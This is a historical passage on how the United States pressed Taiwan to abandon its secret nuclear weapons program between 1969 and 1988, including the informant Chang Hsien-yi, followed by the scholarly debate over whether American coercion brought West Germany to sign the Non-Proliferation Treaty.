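Two years later, in 1969, the program got a reactor anyway when Canada sold INER a 40-megawatt research reactor under safeguards. The Taiwan Research Reactor began running in April 1973. It was the same model as the reactor that made the plutonium for India's 1974 explosion. INER also built a uranium fuel plant with twice the capacity the reactor needed. In February 1973 the American embassy reported that an admiral had direct control of the reactor, that it was considered a military secret and that nobody seemed to have a research program for it.

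### First warnings, 1972 and 1973

President Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972, and the State Department soon asked the CIA whether Taiwan might want its own bomb. The CIA's estimate, completed that November, appears in a second collection, *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr 2007). The analysts believed Taiwan intended to develop the ability to make and test a nuclear device. They calculated that the Canadian reactor could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year, but thought Taiwan was unlikely to have a deliverable weapon before 1978. A later Taipei Times report on the estimate gives 1976 as the earliest date Taiwan could have had a device to test.

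The analysts doubted that Taipei would go as far as testing or stockpiling weapons, because a bomb might provoke Beijing instead of deterring it, and Taiwan could lose the support of Washington and Tokyo. They expected Taiwan to hedge by keeping the option open without using it. This forecast proved more accurate than the dates they gave.

To make a weapon, Taiwan needed a way to reprocess the reactor's spent fuel. The Nixon administration had refused to sell it a reprocessing plant in 1969. In November 1972 a West German diplomat told the State Department that Taipei was negotiating with a German firm for one, and Washington objected in both capitals. Victor Cheng, a senior official of Taiwan's atomic energy agency, called the plant small, but other information suggested it could process fifty tons of fuel a year. American officials first gave Cheng a practical reason to drop the plan. The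 IAEA would have to inspect such a plant constantly and conspicuously, and Beijing, which had taken over China's seat at the United Nations in 1971, was already pressing the agency to end its contacts with Taiwan. If the agency did so, the plant would have no inspectors.

In early February 1973, the German firm withdrew under pressure from the West German foreign ministry. A day after American diplomats in Bonn reported this, Taiwan's foreign minister, Shen Chang-huan, told the American ambassador that his government had decided not to buy the plant. In South Korea three years later, the supplier again gave in before the buyer.

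Cheng spoke openly about a much smaller project, a "hot laboratory" for handling radioactive fuel. According to a State Department cable of March 1973, he said it would separate only 300 grams of plutonium a year. At that rate it would take more than 25 years to get enough for one simple weapon, by the IAEA's reckoning, but the work would teach Taiwanese chemists how to separate plutonium.

In October 1973 Washington learned that Taipei had approached Belgian and French companies about another reprocessing plant. An American study team, already due to visit Taiwan's nuclear installations, arrived in November and picked up hints that some people in the government wanted reprocessing to "keep open military option". The team warned Shen that American nuclear cooperation was at risk, and he assured it that Taiwan had definitely given up the idea of buying a plant. One member, the American diplomat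 William Gleysteen, wrote afterwards that he could not rule out some Taiwanese pushing the government towards weapons work. He advised taking any new suspicion straight to Premier Chiang Ching-kuo, Chiang Kai-shek's son.

Shen's promise lasted less than three years. By the autumn of 1974 the CIA had concluded that Taipei ran its nuclear program "with a weapon option clearly in mind" and could build a nuclear device in about five years. That summer the United States had removed its own nuclear weapons from Taiwan to honour a commitment to Beijing.

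### Chiang Ching-kuo's promise, 1976

Chiang Kai-shek died in 1975, and his son took over. By the summer of 1976, American embassies in Europe were reporting that Taiwan was again negotiating for reprocessing technology. Rudolf Rometsch, the head of the IAEA's safeguards division, inspected the research reactor and saw signs that made him worry about secret reprocessing work at INER. He talked to a *Washington Post* reporter. When American diplomats asked about the interview, he said he had told the reporter only that a pilot plant might eventually reprocess fuel. Ten days later the newspaper made a stronger claim, under the headline "Taiwan Seen Reprocessing Nuclear Fuel".

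By September the State Department had what it called conclusive evidence that INER was secretly trying to acquire reprocessing technology. It demanded that no reprocessing take place on Taiwan. Taiwan's government replied in a note that it would "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing". Ambassador Leonard Unger then met Chiang, who tried to be vague before giving the specific assurance Unger wanted. A few days later the cabinet publicly renounced nuclear weapons and reprocessing technology. The State Department had told Unger not to express satisfaction with any assurance, because it planned to keep checking.

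When Unger told Chiang in October that the monitoring would continue, Chiang offered to host resident American scientists at Taiwan's expense and said they could "work anywhere in the nuclear field". Unger advised against accepting, partly because doing so might imply that Washington was dissatisfied with the IAEA's inspectors. He suggested using the offer to get periodic visits by American teams instead.

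Chiang's promise was in doubt within about two months. The State Department's *ROC Nuclear Intentions* (1976) records a November conversation in which Unger told Taiwan's ambassador in Washington that Taipei was "perhaps not living up completely" to its assurances, though he admitted that his information was not firm. The ambassador replied that it would be stupid to try to set up reprocessing after promising not to. In January 1977 the State Department learned that INER was in touch with a Dutch firm about setting up reprocessing.

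### The crackdown of 1977

An American team inspected Taiwan's nuclear facilities that January. After it explained Washington's tougher attitude towards some kinds of research, INER's leaders "sat in deep silence for several minutes". The team was concerned about the hot laboratory and work on heavy water. Unger thought the team's report confirmed that Taiwan had apparently decided to acquire the ability to build a nuclear explosive, and that INER was carrying out the decision.

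The most suspicious discovery was an exit port, outside the safeguards, in the pond where the research reactor's spent fuel cooled. A man who was probably an IAEA inspector told a member of the American team about it in March. Operators could have taken fuel rods out through the port for secret reprocessing, though nobody had found any fuel missing. Burr (2007), in *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case*, writes that Taiwanese officials had apparently tried to hide the port from the IAEA.

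President Carter's new administration wanted much more than a promise about reprocessing. On 28 March Unger gave Chiang a written list of demands, and the State Department supplied a draft of Taipei's reply. Taiwan was to shut down the research reactor temporarily, send its plutonium to the United States, which had supplied some of it for experiments, and put all present and future nuclear facilities under its nuclear agreement with Washington. It was also to end work on enrichment, heavy water and plutonium separation, redirect INER's research towards nuclear power, and avoid any other activity that Washington judged, after consultation, to be useful for a bomb.

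Taiwan accepted on 12 April, with one minor exception about how to notify the IAEA of the reactor's shutdown, according to the Office of the Historian. Carter wrote "Good" in the margin when his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told him that INER had orders to end its heavy-water reactor project and close the hot laboratory.

By May Taiwan had also cancelled its deal with the Dutch firm, and Unger reported that Taiwan's leaders were making an honest but reluctant effort to comply. Most INER staff had been told by their superiors that their reactor was down for routine maintenance, and only a few officials knew this was a cover story. Unger heard rumours of discontent among the nuclear program's leaders, and he urged Washington to treat Cheng well to strengthen the moderates.

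*The Taiwan Research Reactor* (1977), a State Department cable from that December, lists the terms for restarting the reactor, which show how closely Washington now supervised Taiwan's nuclear research. Taiwan would have to ship all the reactor's spent fuel to a place the United States chose, and pay for preparing and transporting it. Until then, the IAEA would measure the fuel, watch workers move it into dry storage and seal each location. Taiwan could keep no more than about fifty fuel elements in the cooling pond at a time. American officials reviewed INER's research program item by item and barred chemical analysis of spent fuel until both sides agreed on how to distinguish that analysis from reprocessing. The United States would keep its "unlimited access" to every nuclear facility in Taiwan.

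Washington also wanted to convert the reactor to enriched fuel, which would make less plutonium. In the meantime, it would let the reactor run on natural uranium for up to two years, or longer if conversion proved impractical or circumstances outside Taiwan's control delayed it.

### Lasers and the protest of 1978

In July 1978 another American team visited the Chungshan Institute. The institute's director, General Tang, did not want the team there and disagreed with his government's statements against nuclear weapons. The team found research related to laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium, and could not rule out similar work elsewhere.

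Working from censored documents in 2007, Burr thought Chungshan might have been running a secret enrichment program. The instructions for the American protest, released in 2015 as the State Department's *Follow-up to Nuclear Team Visit* (1978), are milder. In a letter to Chiang, who had become president that year, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance accepted that nobody had deliberately evaded the 1977 agreement, because it had been unclear whether the agreement covered the laser work. To remove the doubt, Washington now asked Taiwan to end all such work, at home or abroad. It also complained that after fifteen months INER had still not converted a laboratory designed to make plutonium metal, the form used in bombs.

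Vance still made a blunt threat. He wrote that the laser research had made his government doubt whether it could support the export licence for new Taiwanese power reactors, and that another such case might end American nuclear exports altogether. The threat was more credible because Congress had passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act a few months earlier, allowing the executive branch to cut off a country that broke its nuclear agreement with the United States.

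Unger had never seen Chiang so annoyed. Chiang said that Washington should take his word and that it was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". Within a week he gave in and wrote to Vance that Taiwan was doing no research on enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water production, and had no intention of developing a nuclear device. He also repeated his invitation to American scientists, and this time Unger thought it useful.

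American officials were only partly reassured. An intelligence briefing at about that time found no evidence of a weapons program but recommended close scrutiny of some INER projects. The embassy concluded in 1978 that Taiwan was keeping the weapons "option open", according to the National Security Archive. Events over the next ten years fit the embassy's view better.

### Ten more years of inspections

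On 15 December 1978 Carter announced that the United States would recognise Beijing on 1 January. American forces would leave Taiwan by the end of April 1979, and the defence treaty would end by 1 January 1980, according to the Nautilus Institute's *1978 CINCPAC China Assessment*. A nominally private office, the American Institute in Taiwan, replaced the embassy. Taiwan had feared abandonment for most of the decade, and this came close. At a defence symposium around the turn of the year, a senior Taiwanese official argued for developing nuclear weapons, saying that "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer", but others there opposed him.

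American inspections continued without an embassy or a treaty. A team that visited in May 1979 found no questionable research at INER and described the staff as highly cooperative. In June 1982 Taiwan agreed to let the United States remove all the research reactor's spent fuel. American and Taiwanese officials were discussing a visit to the Chungshan Institute in 1986, according to a list of files released by ISCAP (2014), a federal panel that hears appeals over classified documents.

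But the reactor went on making plutonium. In March 1986 the State Department official John Negroponte reported that it was discharging 180 spent fuel rods a year and that about 2,000 were in storage (Negroponte (1986), in *Taiwan Research Reactor TRR Spent Fuel*). He judged the safeguards adequate. Removing the rods would probably cost about $100 million in all, and the two sides had not agreed how to share most of it. In December 1987, ten years after Washington had asked for the reactor to be converted, officials were still exchanging papers on the conversion.

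They may have been adequate for the fuel in the pond, but the weapons work was elsewhere. David Albright and Andrea Stricker wrote the fullest history of the program, *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program* (Institute for Science and International Security). In their account, General Hau Pei-tsun, the head of the armed forces, ordered INER in 1985 to become able to produce nuclear weapons within three to six months of a decision. He chose this period because the military thought Taiwan could not hold out longer against a Chinese attack.

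Taiwan was too small for an underground nuclear test, so its scientists relied on computer simulations, experiments with high explosives and "cold" tests that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. They planned a small bomb that would fit in a modified fuel tank under a Taiwanese fighter aircraft, as Lo and Chung also report in *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China*. The United States had kept Taiwan from building ballistic missiles that could carry a bomb to the mainland, but it unintentionally helped with this delivery aircraft. Taiwan was also secretly building a fairly large plutonium separation plant.

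The 1977 agreement had relied on telling bomb research apart from civilian research, and Taiwanese officials became very good at disguising bomb research as civilian. Albright and Stricker blame the failure partly on ambiguities in the agreement's text. Washington had also let INER keep its reactor and scientists. In South Korea, Park's program left behind no working reactor or plant, and the renewed effort after 1977 got no further than missiles and some small experiments.

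### Chang Hsien-yi

Washington learned about the new effort largely from a spy, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi. He had joined the program in 1967 as an army captain, and the army later sent him to the United States for nuclear training. In Cheung's CNN interview, *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, Chang recalls that the students all knew they were there to learn skills for a bomb, though nobody had put it in writing. A man who later turned out to be from the CIA invited him to lunch in 1969 or 1970, but he declined. He returned to INER in 1977, led the writing of computer codes to simulate nuclear explosions, and rose to deputy director.

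The CIA approached him again on a trip to the United States in 1980, gave him a lie-detector test and used him for occasional tasks. He became a regular informant in 1984. Every few months he met a case officer at safe houses around Taipei, where he confirmed or corrected what the CIA had heard, described new projects and photographed documents. Albright and Stricker found that he was not an American spy in the 1970s, as many people had assumed, so somebody else was probably passing information then.

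Chang worked inside INER, so he had access that no visiting team could have had. Inspectors saw what INER showed them, and its explanations were hard to disprove. Albright told CNN that American officials "didn't know how to breach this cover story" until Chang supplied evidence that Taiwan could not deny.

Chiang Ching-kuo was dying in January 1988, and Taiwan was moving from martial law towards elections. According to Albright and Stricker, the Reagan administration feared that General Hau would try to seize power after Chiang's death and order the development of nuclear weapons. The CIA took Chang and his family to the United States that month. According to Robert Farley in The Diplomat's *Taiwan’s 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability*, another reason for getting him out was that his information was so specific that Taiwanese intelligence could have identified him as the source,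 and a trial would have embarrassed both governments.

Chiang died on 13 January, and Washington put its demands to his successor, Lee Teng-hui. American officials went to INER and found a hot cell, a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material. The hot cell broke Taiwan's earlier promises, though nobody had separated plutonium there yet. Washington insisted that Taiwan dismantle it and shut down the research reactor for good, and Lee signed a memorandum renouncing nuclear weapons research. Burr mentions the memorandum in his 2007 collection, but its text was still secret then.

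This time the United States removed Taiwan's means of building a bomb as well as securing a promise not to build one. Taiwan handed over the reactor's heavy water and, over the next few years, most of its spent fuel. Fifty trucks filled the secret plutonium plant with concrete, using most of the island's concrete output for a day. Taiwan also banned nuclear research in its military programs and secret military research in its nuclear programs. By late 1988, Farley writes, the United States no longer had significant concerns.

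The public learned some of this in March. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that Taiwan's defence minister had disclosed a warrant for Chang's arrest, while newspapers in Taipei speculated that he had fled with plans for a bomb. Ten days later the Los Angeles Times relayed a *New York Times* report that American pressure had led Taiwan to stop building a secret plutonium plant.

### How near Taiwan came

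Accounts of the program's progress differ widely. Cheung writes that proliferation experts believe it was near completion in 1988. Farley writes that the government wanted to be able to build a bomb within a few months, before Beijing or Washington could intervene, but had no specific intention of building one. Burr cites a senior Taiwanese military figure who said in 2000 that Taiwan had achieved a controlled nuclear reaction at about the time Chang left. Taken literally, that claim describes little progress, because every working reactor sustains a controlled reaction and Taiwan's research reactor had been doing so since 1973.

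Some of the disagreement is about which part of the program to measure. By 1988 Taiwan had an advanced design, an aircraft to carry the weapon and a large stock of plutonium in spent fuel. It had no finished plant to extract the plutonium, and without one the design was of no use. General Hau's three to six months was a target, and Taiwan had probably not reached it when the Americans arrived. It might have reached it within a few years, especially if the fuel had stayed on the island.

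The evidence for the 1980s is also thinner than for the 1970s. Most of the American documents Burr used cover the period up to 1980. Albright and Stricker relied partly on interviews with former American officials and on Chang's descriptions, according to the publisher's summary at Barnes & Noble. The officials and Chang both had some reason to remember the threat they helped stop as serious. Their book also has critics, including Ordeman (2023), who gave it two stars out of five in *Review Essay*. But the concrete-filled building and the closed reactor are hard to explain if the program was only on paper.

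Taiwan does not seem to have thought much about how it would use a bomb. Albright and Stricker found no strong nuclear strategy and no set conditions for using the weapon. The government apparently believed that announcing it had a bomb would be enough to deter China.

### Why the leverage lasted

Washington kept its hold over Taipei after ending the defence treaty, even though it could no longer threaten to end it. Taiwan had no other protector, and it was still buying American weapons that it could hardly get elsewhere. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 provided for those sales, but Washington still decided on each one. In February 1982 a Taiwanese newspaper reported that Secretary of State Alexander Haig had suggested sales could fall if China followed a peaceful policy. Taiwan's leaders asked for an explanation the next day, according to the Global Taiwan Institute. Snyder's argument that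 a vague commitment gives a patron more bargaining power than a firm one fits Taiwan after 1979 well.

Taiwan also relied on the United States for much of its electricity. Its first power reactor was a General Electric model, according to the Multinational Monitor (1986), and the United States was the main supplier of enriched uranium for its power stations. Every shipment needed a licence. In October 1978 the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, asked the State Department whether a proposed export of nuclear material to Taiwan would harm American security. In 1989, ten years after recognition ended, the NRC was still handling applications to export fuel for the Chinshan power station and still asking for a letter of assurance (NRC, 1989). Taiwan could not easily turn to other suppliers either. When West German firms wanted to join Taiwanese reactor projects in 1980, American officials proposed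 that Taipei's promises to Washington also cover the German equipment.

Albright and Stricker conclude that Taiwan gave up the bomb because it could not withstand American pressure, even though its conflict with China was unresolved and it did not fully trust the United States. They think patrons underestimate their leverage over such allies. Their account fits 1988 well, but the earlier years less so. From 1973 to 1978 Taiwan gave way each time Washington protested, and each time American officials soon found something else to protest about. After Washington ended the alliance, Taiwan's military pushed harder for a bomb. Pressure got results quickly but left Taiwan's motive for seeking a bomb in place, as Lanoszka would expect. The results lasted only once the reactor and its fuel were gone.

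Other circumstances made Taiwan easier to stop. China was likely to respond to a Taiwanese bomb with force, which made the bomb dangerous for Taiwan itself. Deng Xiaoping warned of this, and Chang took the warning seriously. Burr adds that the United States did nearly everything in secret, and that Chiang was an autocrat who did not have to defend his concessions to voters. Taiwan was also unusually easy to watch, because professors, West German diplomats and at least one colonel told American officials what they knew.

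Hunter writes in *The Changing Global Politics of Nuclear Weapons* that Taiwan has kept Lee's promise and shows no sign of seeking nuclear weapons now, in contrast to South Korea, where debate about them is increasingly open. Albright and Stricker think Taiwan is very unlikely to revive its program and estimate that doing so would take several years.

### Traitor or patriot

Taiwanese opinion on Chang is divided. Alexander Huang, who teaches strategic studies at Tamkang University, calls him a traitor and thinks the weapons would have been useful in bargaining with Beijing. Others object that one officer decided on his own that the island was better off without a deterrent. Su Tzu-yun, of the government-backed Institute for National Defense and Security Research, thinks the loss has done little harm, because precise conventional missiles can now destroy a Chinese landing force, which is what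 the generals wanted tactical nuclear weapons for.

Albright and Stricker want Taiwan's government to recognise Chang as a hero. Albright argues that a successful program would have made a Chinese attack more likely and might have led Washington to cut its military aid. But Farley thinks a Taiwanese bomb might have lowered the risk of war with China, though it would have been very bad for efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He adds that ending the program kept Taiwan dependent on the United States for its security.

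Chang has given several reasons for what he did. In 2017 he said he had feared that ambitious politicians would use the weapons, according to Focus Taiwan. He told CNN that the 1986 Chernobyl disaster had strengthened his resolve and that he did not want a conflict with the mainland. He also told CNN he believed "we are all Chinese", a view that many people in Taiwan today would reject. He denies betraying anyone. The warrant for his arrest expired in 2000, but he has never returned to Taiwan, and he said he was unsure how people there would receive him.

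## West Germany and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

West Germany was harder for the United States to press than South Korea or Taiwan. It lay on the front line in Europe, so Washington could not leave it undefended without endangering the rest of NATO. It was also growing rich. Lanoszka notes that its gold reserves rose by about 135 percent between 1956 and 1962, while the United States was losing gold. West Germany also had the industry to make the nuclear technology that South Korea and Taiwan had to buy. According to the National Security Archive, American intelligence estimated in 1966 that it could produce enough fissile material for a nuclear weapon within two years.

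Unlike South Korea and Taiwan, West Germany is not known to have run a bomb program of its own. The United States wanted a binding promise that it never would, and West Germany gave one by signing the NPT in 1969. Scholars disagree about how much American threats influenced that decision.

### The pledge of 1954 and the talks with France and Italy

In 1954 the Western allies agreed to end their occupation of West Germany and bring it into NATO. In return, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised not to make nuclear weapons on West German soil, though the promise did not cover making them elsewhere. Adenauer later told President Kennedy that the promise held as long as "circumstances remain unchanged", and that John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, had agreed to this. American officials looked into the claim about Dulles in 1962 and could not confirm it.

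Lanoszka traces Adenauer's interest in the bomb to a newspaper story. The Eisenhower administration was trying to save money by relying more on nuclear weapons and less on soldiers, which already worried the government in Bonn. On 13 July 1956 *The New York Times* reported that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to cut the US Army by a third. The report was unsubstantiated, and Eisenhower thought he could not withdraw divisions from Europe at the time. But Adenauer wrote to Dulles that Europe was losing confidence in the United States. In the autumn he predicted that American troops would leave Germany within four years, and in October he moved Franz Josef Strauss, his minister for atomic affairs, to the defence ministry.

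By December 1957 West Germany had quietly joined France and Italy in a project to develop nuclear weapons. This did not break the letter of the 1954 pledge, because the work could take place in France. Charles de Gaulle cancelled the project in June 1958, after returning to power, without consulting his partners. American officials had known about it but were unsure how far it involved weapons. Eisenhower had no objection to a West German bomb, on the principle of "one main enemy at a time", according to the Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*. The project was West Germany's most serious move towards the bomb, and it ended without testing whether American pressure could have stopped it.

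The Wilson Center's *Strategic Gossip* previews research arguing that others have exaggerated West Germany's willingness to get the bomb. According to this research, they mistake joint projects with allies for national ambition, and they combine what Bonn might have wanted in the 1950s with a nuclear industry it acquired a decade later. American records from the early 1960s mostly support this view. In July 1962 the US embassy in Bonn found no deliberate intention to start a weapons program, although it thought some leaders had the possibility at the back of their minds. An intelligence estimate in June 1963 also found no plans for one.

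Lanoszka thinks West Germany was hedging in these years, mostly through diplomacy. It resisted early drafts of a non-proliferation treaty, and its politicians sometimes exploited American fears about what future West German leaders might do.

### The shared NATO force

Kennedy took those fears more seriously than Eisenhower had. His administration backed the Multilateral Force (MLF), a proposed fleet of ships carrying nuclear missiles, with crews from several NATO countries. Kennedy told the Soviet foreign minister that one of its purposes was to make the Germans less likely to press for their own nuclear weapons.

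West Germany wanted the force for a different reason, which was to tie American nuclear weapons more closely to Europe. According to an American analysis from February 1965, published by the National Security Archive (1965), the Germans saw the six American divisions on their soil as the real guarantee of their defence and wanted the nuclear tie as extra insurance. The government and most articulate opinion in the country rejected a purely German bomb.

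Few others were keen on the MLF. Britain wanted to keep its own deterrent, and de Gaulle disliked anything that bound Western Europe more tightly to the United States. The Soviet Union came to reject any non-proliferation treaty that allowed for the MLF. Kennedy suspected that the Germans would lose interest once they realised "how little they were getting for their money". President Johnson quietly let the plan drop between late 1964 and early 1965, although the United States did not fully disavow it until ready to settle the treaty with the Soviet Union.

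American officials still treated Bonn gently. Before West Germany's 1965 election, they assured its ambassador that they did not support a British draft of the treaty (record at the National Security Archive). In October 1966 Secretary of State Dean Rusk changed course, and a breakthrough followed in secret talks with the Soviet Union. The new chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, complained that Washington had not consulted him properly. An American official drafting a reply in March 1967 wrote that the United States was now "victimized by our previous record" of standing up for German interests (memorandum at the National Security Archive).

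### Gerzhoy's theory of conditional protection

In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), the political scientist Gene Gerzhoy argues that American threats stopped West Germany from getting the bomb. He reasons that a state facing a dangerous enemy can never be sure its patron will still be willing to fight for it in ten or twenty years, so it has reason to want a bomb of its own as well as the patron's protection. By his count, twelve of twenty-seven American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War, including some that hosted large American garrisons.

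If this is right, a patron has to threaten to withdraw its military protection if the ally keeps pursuing a bomb, and promise to maintain or increase that protection if the ally stops. Promises alone would not be enough, but they give the ally something to lose by continuing. Whether this works depends on how much the ally needs the patron's forces. West Germany could not hold off the Soviet army alone, so by this measure it was easy to coerce, despite its wealth.

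Gerzhoy's evidence for the 1960s builds partly on the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who found that the United States pressed Bonn hard in 1963. That January, Adenauer signed a friendship treaty with de Gaulle, and Washington feared that the two would cooperate on nuclear matters. Trachtenberg argues that the Kennedy administration then pushed Adenauer to make way for a more pro-American chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, and got West Germany to sign the treaty banning nuclear tests above ground.

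The central episode in the NPT case was a February 1968 meeting between Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, and Rainer Barzel, who led Kiesinger's party group in parliament. Rostow said that if West Germany refused to sign and built its own weapons, it would tear the alliance apart and might well "be destroyed" in the difficult period that followed. In Gerzhoy's account, West German leaders then faced "unsustainable pressure" to sign. In his view, the West German government was already giving way during 1967, when Kiesinger went from publicly attacking the treaty to privately telling the Americans he would not block it.

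Nicholas Miller, a scholar of American non-proliferation policy, finds the case convincing in *Article Review 50* (2016). He thinks it explains, as rival theories can't, why West Germany was interested in a bomb even though it had perhaps the strongest commitment the United States had ever given, including hundreds of thousands of troops and physical access to American nuclear weapons.

But Miller asks what an ally needs to be offered. Gerzhoy at first suggests troops and consultation on strategy, but in his own account Bonn showed renewed interest in nuclear weapons after Johnson dropped the MLF, which suggests that a share in controlling the weapons mattered too. Miller also asks why allies seek nuclear weapons if they can expect their patron to punish them. He answers that the United States had no reputation for enforcing non-proliferation until the 1970s, so West Germany may not have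 expected the pressure.

### Did Washington threaten to leave?

Kennedy did describe such a threat in September 1962, when he told the British defence minister, Peter Thorneycroft, that a German bomb program would make Washington think again about keeping troops in Europe, and that it "might even have to 'haul out'". The remark shows what Kennedy was prepared to consider, but because he made it to a British minister, it is much weaker evidence that anyone in Bonn felt threatened. Five months later the West German defence minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, promised Kennedy that there would be no nuclear "adventures", with or without the French, but he was not giving up much because there was so little sign of a program at the time.

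Lanoszka rejects most of Trachtenberg's reading of 1963. Adenauer's party had agreed after the 1961 election to its coalition partner's demand that he step down, and Erhard was popular as the manager of the economic recovery. Lanoszka accepts that West Germany signed the test ban for the sake of the alliance, but its leaders' main worry was that East Germany would sign too and gain diplomatic recognition.

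During the 1960s, money was the only issue over which Washington openly and repeatedly made its troop presence in West Germany conditional. By 1963, keeping six divisions there cost the United States about $675 million a year in foreign exchange, and Washington wanted Bonn to offset this by buying American weapons. In October 1963 Rusk told von Hassel privately that the troops depended on these payments. The next day he promised publicly that all six divisions would stay "as long as there is need for them". The threat was hard to believe because withdrawal would also have hurt the United States.

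Lanoszka uses the payments to show how little such threats achieved. In the first year of the 1964 agreement, West Germany paid $267 million of the $1.14 billion it had promised. Blankenship (2018), in *Promises under Pressure*, however, finds that the United States extracted significant contributions from West Germany in the same decade by combining reassurance with threats of abandonment. Blankenship (2020) counts four purchase agreements between 1961 and 1967, each worth about $1 billion. Both accounts can be right, since Bonn signed large agreements and then paid late. This is mixed evidence for Gerzhoy's theory, because the threats secured signatures, which the NPT required, but did not reliably change what Bonn did afterwards.

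In 1967 the two governments and Britain settled the dispute and agreed that Washington could withdraw 35,000 military personnel. That was more than Nixon later withdrew from South Korea, yet it did not lead West Germany to seek nuclear weapons again. Lanoszka's theory can explain this, because he expects allies to panic over large withdrawals that the patron makes unilaterally. But his account of 1956 is harder to separate from Gerzhoy's than he suggests. If an unconfirmed newspaper report could prompt Adenauer to seek a bomb while the troops were still there, no garrison could have reassured him completely.

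### The fight over signing

Lanoszka objects on several grounds to the weight Gerzhoy puts on Rostow's warning. The warning was supposed to sway Chancellor Kiesinger, but he never signed the treaty. West Germany had already decided against a bomb of its own, so Rostow was threatening to punish it for something it did not plan to do. Barzel also left the warning out of his written summary of the conversation for Kiesinger. Jonas Schneider, who debated the case with Gerzhoy in *The United States and West Germany's Quest for Nuclear Weapons* (Schneider and Gerzhoy, 2016), has also pointed out that Johnson's administration had decided to rely on friendly persuasion.

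The timing is also a problem for Gerzhoy's account. In April 1967, ten months before Rostow spoke to Barzel, Kiesinger told Vice President Hubert Humphrey that the NPT was a "serious problem" but that he disagreed with conservatives who called it politically unacceptable (Wilson Center, *US Embassy Bonn Telegram 11806 to State Department*, 1967). Kiesinger's position could reflect the heavy pressure that Gerzhoy finds in 1967. Lanoszka suggests instead that Kiesinger's earlier attacks were a way of bargaining over the treaty's text.

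In late August 1968, after Soviet forces had crushed the reform movement in Czechoslovakia, Kiesinger asked the Foreign Office to examine the consequences of not signing the treaty. The Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969* summarises the replies. Wilhelm Grewe, the ambassador to NATO, predicted a severe test for the alliance if West Germany's refusal made the treaty fail, but thought his country could get through it. Swidbert Schnippenkötter, the disarmament commissioner, expected "a certain annoyance" among American Democrats and little more. Both men opposed the treaty and had reason to play down the risks. Still, it's hard to see how they could have been so calm if Washington had clearly threatened seven months earlier to abandon West Germany.

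Supporters of the treaty were more afraid of the consequences of refusing to sign. Egon Bahr, Foreign Minister Willy Brandt's closest adviser, wrote in 1968 that a refusal would seriously strain relations with "our protector, the United States". He also expected it to isolate West Germany from its other allies once they had signed. Brandt warned that if West Germany stayed out, nobody would be prepared to defend it. These statements are better evidence for Gerzhoy's argument than Rostow's warning is, because they show West German leaders connecting the treaty with their country's protection. Neither man needed an American ultimatum to make the connection. Lanoszka accepts that the alliance limited Bonn's choices in this way, but he calls the pressure diffuse and doubts that one can trace it to particular threats.

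A split in Kiesinger's coalition held up the signature. His Christian Democrats governed with Brandt's Social Democrats and the Bavarian conservatives, whose leader, Strauss, was by then finance minister. Strauss wrote to Kiesinger in February 1967 that he would "fight against" the treaty (Strauß, in *Letter, Minister Franz J. Strauss to Chancellor Kurt G. Kiesinger*), and he was ready to bring down the government over it. Opponents compared the NPT to the Versailles treaty of 1919. They objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and feared that the Soviet Union would use the treaty's wording against NATO's nuclear arrangements. According to the National Security Archive's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), an American background paper from April of that year, Bonn was also reluctant to give up access to atomic power for good while Moscow still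 blocked German reunification.

The election of 28 September 1969 ended the deadlock. Brandt became chancellor in a coalition without the conservatives, and West Germany signed the NPT on 28 November. Brandt wanted better relations with Eastern Europe, and signing was one of the things the Soviet bloc expected from him. President Nixon's administration mostly stayed out of it. One American document credited the progress to an "absence of pressure", which had made Germans less emotional about the treaty.

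American coercion therefore can't explain when West Germany signed the treaty. It better explains why Bonn had so few alternatives. Kiesinger had said in 1966 that West Germany could not reject a non-proliferation treaty, and in 1969 he conceded that there was ultimately nothing one could do against a superpower. West Germany's dependence on American protection probably made signing a matter of time, and the election determined the timing. This is consistent with Gerzhoy's point about dependence, but there is little documentation of the explicit threats that supposedly turned that dependence into a decision to sign.

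### What Bonn received and what it kept

West Germany bargained for nearly three years and got a lot in return. In 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara proposed giving priority to NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, in which allies without nuclear weapons could see information about the alliance's nuclear forces and discuss their use. The group could only consult, which gave Bonn less than it had hoped to get from the Multilateral Force (MLF). By then West Germany had little choice, since France had left NATO's military command and both Washington and London had turned against sharing the weapons themselves.

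Other concessions concerned the treaty itself. West German officials feared that IAEA inspections would expose their nuclear industry to industrial espionage, some of it by Soviet inspectors. The superpowers agreed that EURATOM, the European Community's atomic agency, could carry out the inspections under IAEA rules. They also limited the treaty's first term to twenty-five years. The United States also stated unilaterally that a future federal European state could have nuclear weapons if Britain or France was part of it. West Germany recorded its conditions in a declaration and a note attached to its signature. Its parliament voted on ratification in February 1974, and the government completed ratification in 1975.

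Unlike South Korea and Taiwan, West Germany kept the technology, including both enrichment and reprocessing, and it went on developing gas centrifuges for enriching uranium after it signed the treaty. By 1976 it was operating seven power reactors and building twelve more. The political scientist George Quester had estimated in 1970 that within several years its reactors would be able to produce enough plutonium for 200 bombs a year. In the mid-1970s West Germany also agreed to sell sensitive nuclear technology to Brazil, over American objections. Washington could not demand the closure of West German plants as it did with Taiwan's, so it had to rely on the promise and inspections it had obtained.

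The promise has lasted, and the united Germany repeated it in the Two-Plus-Four Treaty of 1990, the agreement with the four former occupying powers that allowed unification. The promise was probably the most important condition for other countries to accept a united Germany, according to a published lecture by the historian Wolfgang Krieger.

### A French umbrella in 2026

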